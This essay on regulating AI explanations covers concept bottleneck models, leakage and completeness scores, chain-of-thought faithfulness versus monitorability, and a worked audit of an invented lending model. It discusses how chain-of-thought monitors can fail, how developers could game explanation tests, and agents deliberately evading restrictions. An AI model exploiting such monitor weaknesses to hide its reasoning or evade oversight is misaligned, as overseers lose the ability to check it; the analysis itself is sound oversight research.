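A rule might instead set a minimum completeness score. On simple photographs, Wang and Paschke's random dictionary phrases would pass most thresholds. A long list of sensible concepts would also pass if their soft scores leaked information beyond the concepts themselves.

A developer could pass a completeness threshold by making the model worse, because completeness divides the concepts' accuracy above chance by the model's. Take an x-ray model that is right 90% of the time, where chance is 50% and the concepts alone reach 70%. Completeness is 0.20/0.40, or 0.50. If the developer switches to a model with 75% accuracy and keeps the same concepts, completeness rises to 0.20/0.25, or 0.80. The explanation contains no more information than before, and more patients get the wrong grade. A threshold therefore needs a fixed reference model that the developer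 can't choose.

Requiring complete explanations from language models would favour publishing the whole raw reasoning trace. That could run to thousands of words, which few loan applicants would read, and it might still omit reasoning the model did without writing it down.

How hard it is to comply honestly depends on whether people already have names for the features that matter, as they largely did for one of Yuksekgonul and colleagues' skin-lesion tasks but not for CIFAR-100. A high minimum score would be easy to meet in some branches of medicine but would rule out accurate models elsewhere. Requiring developers to publish the score instead, measured with rounded concepts, would avoid this problem. Deployers could then see how much of the model's accuracy the explanation covers and decide whether that is enough.

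### If concepts must not leak

A limit on leakage scores gives developers an incentive to move the extra information out of the concept scores and into another part of the model. Skirzyński and colleagues' energy-based model, which bypasses its concepts, would pass easily. A model with a poor encoder could also pass, because lost information offsets leakage in the usual score.

A strict ban on leakage can greatly reduce a model's performance, as the gap of about 26 points between Espinosa Zarlenga's two bird models suggests. The ban would also cover benign leakage, which doesn't interfere with corrections.

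Most deployers care more about what happens when someone corrects a score than about how many bits it carries. A rule could require that confirming a correct concept rarely turns a correct prediction into a wrong one. A model that ignores its concepts would easily pass this test, so the tester would also need to hold every other path at a neutral value and count how many predictions change. Together, the two tests show whether the named concepts affect the output and whether they do so in the way their names suggest.

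### If the working and the report must be separate

The remaining option is to give readers a separate report, since they and the model may need different text. The model works in whatever form gives the best answers, so its accuracy is unaffected. The developer then has to test how well the report matches the model's working.

How much a legibility requirement achieves then depends on the test. A developer who could choose the test would probably choose an easy one, such as Kim and Lee's check that the report ends with the same answer. The developer might also train the model to pass a particular test, and Hase and Potts found that a model that discloses one kind of cue may not disclose others. So someone other than the developer should choose the test cases and keep them secret until the test.

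Outside testers would also need the raw reasoning, which providers such as OpenAI and Anthropic withhold from customers. They could get confidential access, as financial auditors do, but somebody would have to pay for it and protect the data.

A more serious drawback is that this arrangement removes pressure to keep the working readable. If it drifts into text that no tester can follow, the link becomes much harder to check. Showing that the model needs its written reasoning would not be enough either. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) tested four models from the Qwen-3 and Gemma-4 families and found that monitoring sometimes failed even when the answer depended on the text.

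### Separate evidence for faithfulness and monitorability

In their November 2026 paper on oversight, Li and colleagues argue that faithfulness and monitorability can each fail while the other holds, so evidence for one isn't evidence for the other. By their definition, a trace or response is monitorable if a particular monitor can use it to detect a particular thing in new cases more accurately than a simple baseline can.

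One of their two case studies used 200 tasks in which a model looked for security flaws in code. To test whether a stated reasoning step mattered, they suppressed the pattern of internal activity associated with identifying a flaw. This changed the verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 for random patterns, so the step seems to have had some influence. Yet the panel of language models described earlier judged the same reasoning poorly. Across three models, it labelled only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect.

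In one case, the model's explanation was that some code would write past the end of its memory because zero bytes inside a string would make the program underestimate the string's length. In C, a zero byte marks the end of a string. Both the function that measures the length and the functions that copy the text stop there, so the measured length matches what the program copies. The panel unanimously accepted the explanation, but a human expert with the same material rejected it.

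The other study ran the opposite way. The researchers added a note to factual questions saying that an expert endorsed a wrong option. A monitor correctly identified whether the note had changed the answer in all 22 cases, but seven attempts to find a specific place inside the model where the note took effect all failed. About 73% of the traces mentioned the note, which doesn't show that they described its influence correctly. The monitor didn't need the traces, since a rule that used only the final answer also got all 22 cases right.

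Both studies illustrate how the two properties can separate, but they are weak evidence of how often this happens. The effect on verdicts in the security study just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance, and 22 cases are very few. In the larger experiment by Lewis-Lim and colleagues, shorter traces usually lost faithfulness but mostly stayed monitorable, which is stronger evidence that training can affect one property more than the other.

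Li and colleagues propose that anyone making a claim about a model's reasoning should attach a short statement. It would name the property claimed and the material examined, and mark each link in the argument as supported, unsupported or assumed. They give the example of a university auditing a tutoring assistant that may defer to authority:

| Proposed use | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Flag answers that an authority claim has swayed, in similar cases | Justified | The monitor got all 22 test cases right |
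| Treat the answer as based on the stated reasoning | Conditional | Nobody has yet edited the reasoning to see whether the answer changes |
| Show students the trace as an account of how the assistant reached its answer | Not justified | The tests did not show that the trace matches the computation |

A law that requires only transparency does not distinguish between these uses. The statement would be easy to write, though the tests needed to support it may be expensive.

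The researchers argue that a good monitor can succeed without a faithful trace, as theirs did. This is their reply to the objection that better monitors will soon close the gap, though they accept that newer models may do better than their panel. Once monitors surpass people, agreement with human judges will no longer show that the monitors are right. Testers would then need other evidence, such as the result of running an attack to see whether the flaw is real.

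### Simple models, partial explanations or tests of behaviour

For high-stakes decisions, Rudin recommends avoiding the problem by using models that people can read directly. This rule would be workable for loans and other decisions based on tables of data. The formula that makes the decision is also the explanation, so editing the explanation means editing the model, and anyone can measure the effect on accuracy. Article 13 doesn't require such models and allows any system whose output deployers can interpret.

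The proposal is harder to apply to advanced AI. Gao and colleagues' sparse language models needed far more computing power than ordinary ones and were still only partly readable. For now, a rule that allowed only readable models would keep language models out of high-stakes work. Some people would welcome that, but they should argue for it openly, since such a rule restricts use more than it sets a standard for explanations.

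Others, including Espinosa Zarlenga, think partial explanations are good enough, and the phrase "main elements" in Article 86 also implies that an explanation can leave things out. Li and colleagues agree that imperfect traces can be useful, provided developers say which monitor they tested, on which cases and against what baseline. But the missing part may be the one that matters. If income explains most of a bank's decisions but one applicant's neighbourhood decided theirs, an explanation based on income would be accurate about the model in general and useless to that applicant.

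Another response is to judge systems by what they do. The UK institute's definition of monitorability already includes actions and outputs, and Article 13 calls for performance to be reported by group. Rewriting an explanation can't improve the results of behavioural tests, so those results are a good minimum for any rule. But testers learn only about the situations they try, and Alavi found that a test that counts changed labels can miss shortcuts. A behavioural test may also show that a model wrongly refuses more people in one group, but not why.

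Explanations matter most after something has gone wrong. Taylor and colleagues count understanding what happened after an incident as part of oversight, and an investigator who has only a log of an agent's actions may struggle to tell a mistake from a deliberate attempt to evade a restriction. A sensible requirement would therefore start with tests of behaviour, then add explanations for the people who need them and test each explanation for its intended use. An applicant needs to know what would have changed the decision, while an investigator needs a record that someone has checked against what the model actually relied on.

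### An audit of one edit

An invented example shows how an auditor could check an edit in practice. A lender uses a concept bottleneck model with two concepts, "missed payments" and "short credit history". It has 1,000 test applicants, and to keep the arithmetic simple, they default exactly when both concepts are present:

| Missed payments | Short credit history | Applicants | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
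| yes | yes | 300 | default |
| yes | no | 200 | repay |
| no | yes | 200 | repay |
| no | no | 300 | repay |

In each row, a tenth of the applicants recently arrived from abroad. The original model scores both concepts correctly and makes no mistakes.

A reviewer decides that counting a short credit history against applicants is unfair to young people, and deletes the concept. The developer then retrains the whole model jointly. The application files still contain clues to credit history, such as the age of the applicant's oldest bank account, so the retrained encoder adds them to its one remaining score, "missed payments". Among people who have missed payments, that score is now 0.95 for those with a short history and 0.60 for those with a long one. It is 0.05 for everyone else. The label predictor rejects anyone who scores above 0.80.

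The clue is misleading for the newcomers, because their bank accounts are all new even if they have long credit histories in another country. The original encoder learned from credit history labels and could recognise these cases, but the new one gives 0.95 to every newcomer with missed payments.

| Check | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 100% | 98% |
| Concept accuracy | 100% | 100% |
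| Completeness, soft scores | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Completeness, rounded scores | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| Leakage (CTL) in "missed payments" | 0 | 0.43 |
| Accuracy after staff confirm every concept | 100% | 80% |
| How often the "missed payments" score reveals credit history, among people with missed payments | 60% | 96% |
| Accuracy for newcomers | 100% | 80% |
| Accuracy for everyone else | 100% | 100% |

The top two rows are the ones developers usually report, and they look excellent. The explanation has also become shorter and seems fairer.

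Completeness uses the original model as the reference in both columns. Guessing "repay" for everyone is right 70% of the time. With rounded scores, the remaining concept reaches 80%, so completeness is (80 − 70)/(100 − 70), or 0.33. With soft scores, the concept reaches 98%, so completeness is (98 − 70)/(100 − 70), or 0.93, and the edit would pass a rule with a threshold of 0.90.

The leakage score (CTL) explains the difference. The label's entropy is 0.88 bits. Knowing whether someone has actually missed payments gives 0.40 bits of information about the label, but the model's score gives 0.77. The CTL is the excess divided by the entropy, (0.77 − 0.40)/0.88, which is 0.43 when calculated from the unrounded inputs.

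Next, the auditor has staff confirm each applicant's missed payments and enter 1 or 0. Every entry is correct, but accuracy falls from 98% to 80% because 180 people's scores rise from 0.60 to 1 and the model now refuses them. The intervention loss would not show this drop, as it did not for the eight arthritis patients, because a new label predictor trained on the true concept would also reach only 80%. The auditor also needs to compare accuracy before and after the confirmations.

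To look for substitutes, the auditor tries to predict the deleted concept from the remaining score. Among the 500 people with missed payments, guessing "short history" every time is right for 300, or 60%. Using the remaining score, the auditor is right for 480, or 96%. The model's decisions also show that it still depends on credit history. It refuses everyone with missed payments and a short history, but only 10% of those with missed payments and a long one. The gap in refusal rates was 100 percentage points before the edit and is now 90, so the edit has barely helped the young people it was meant to protect.

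All 20 new mistakes are rejections of newcomers with long credit histories who would have repaid. These applicants make up 2% of the total, but 29% of the newcomers who would have repaid. If one of them asked for an explanation under Article 86, the lender would cite missed payments. The newcomer could point to other people with missed payments who got loans, but would not learn that the age of a bank account had made the difference.

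The lender could properly remove the influence of credit history by rounding the score and training a new label predictor on the true concept. That model would refuse everyone with missed payments, whatever their history, including 200 people who would have repaid. Its accuracy would be 80%. The lender could instead restore the deleted concept and defend its use openly, which would bring accuracy back to 100% and give refused applicants something specific to dispute.
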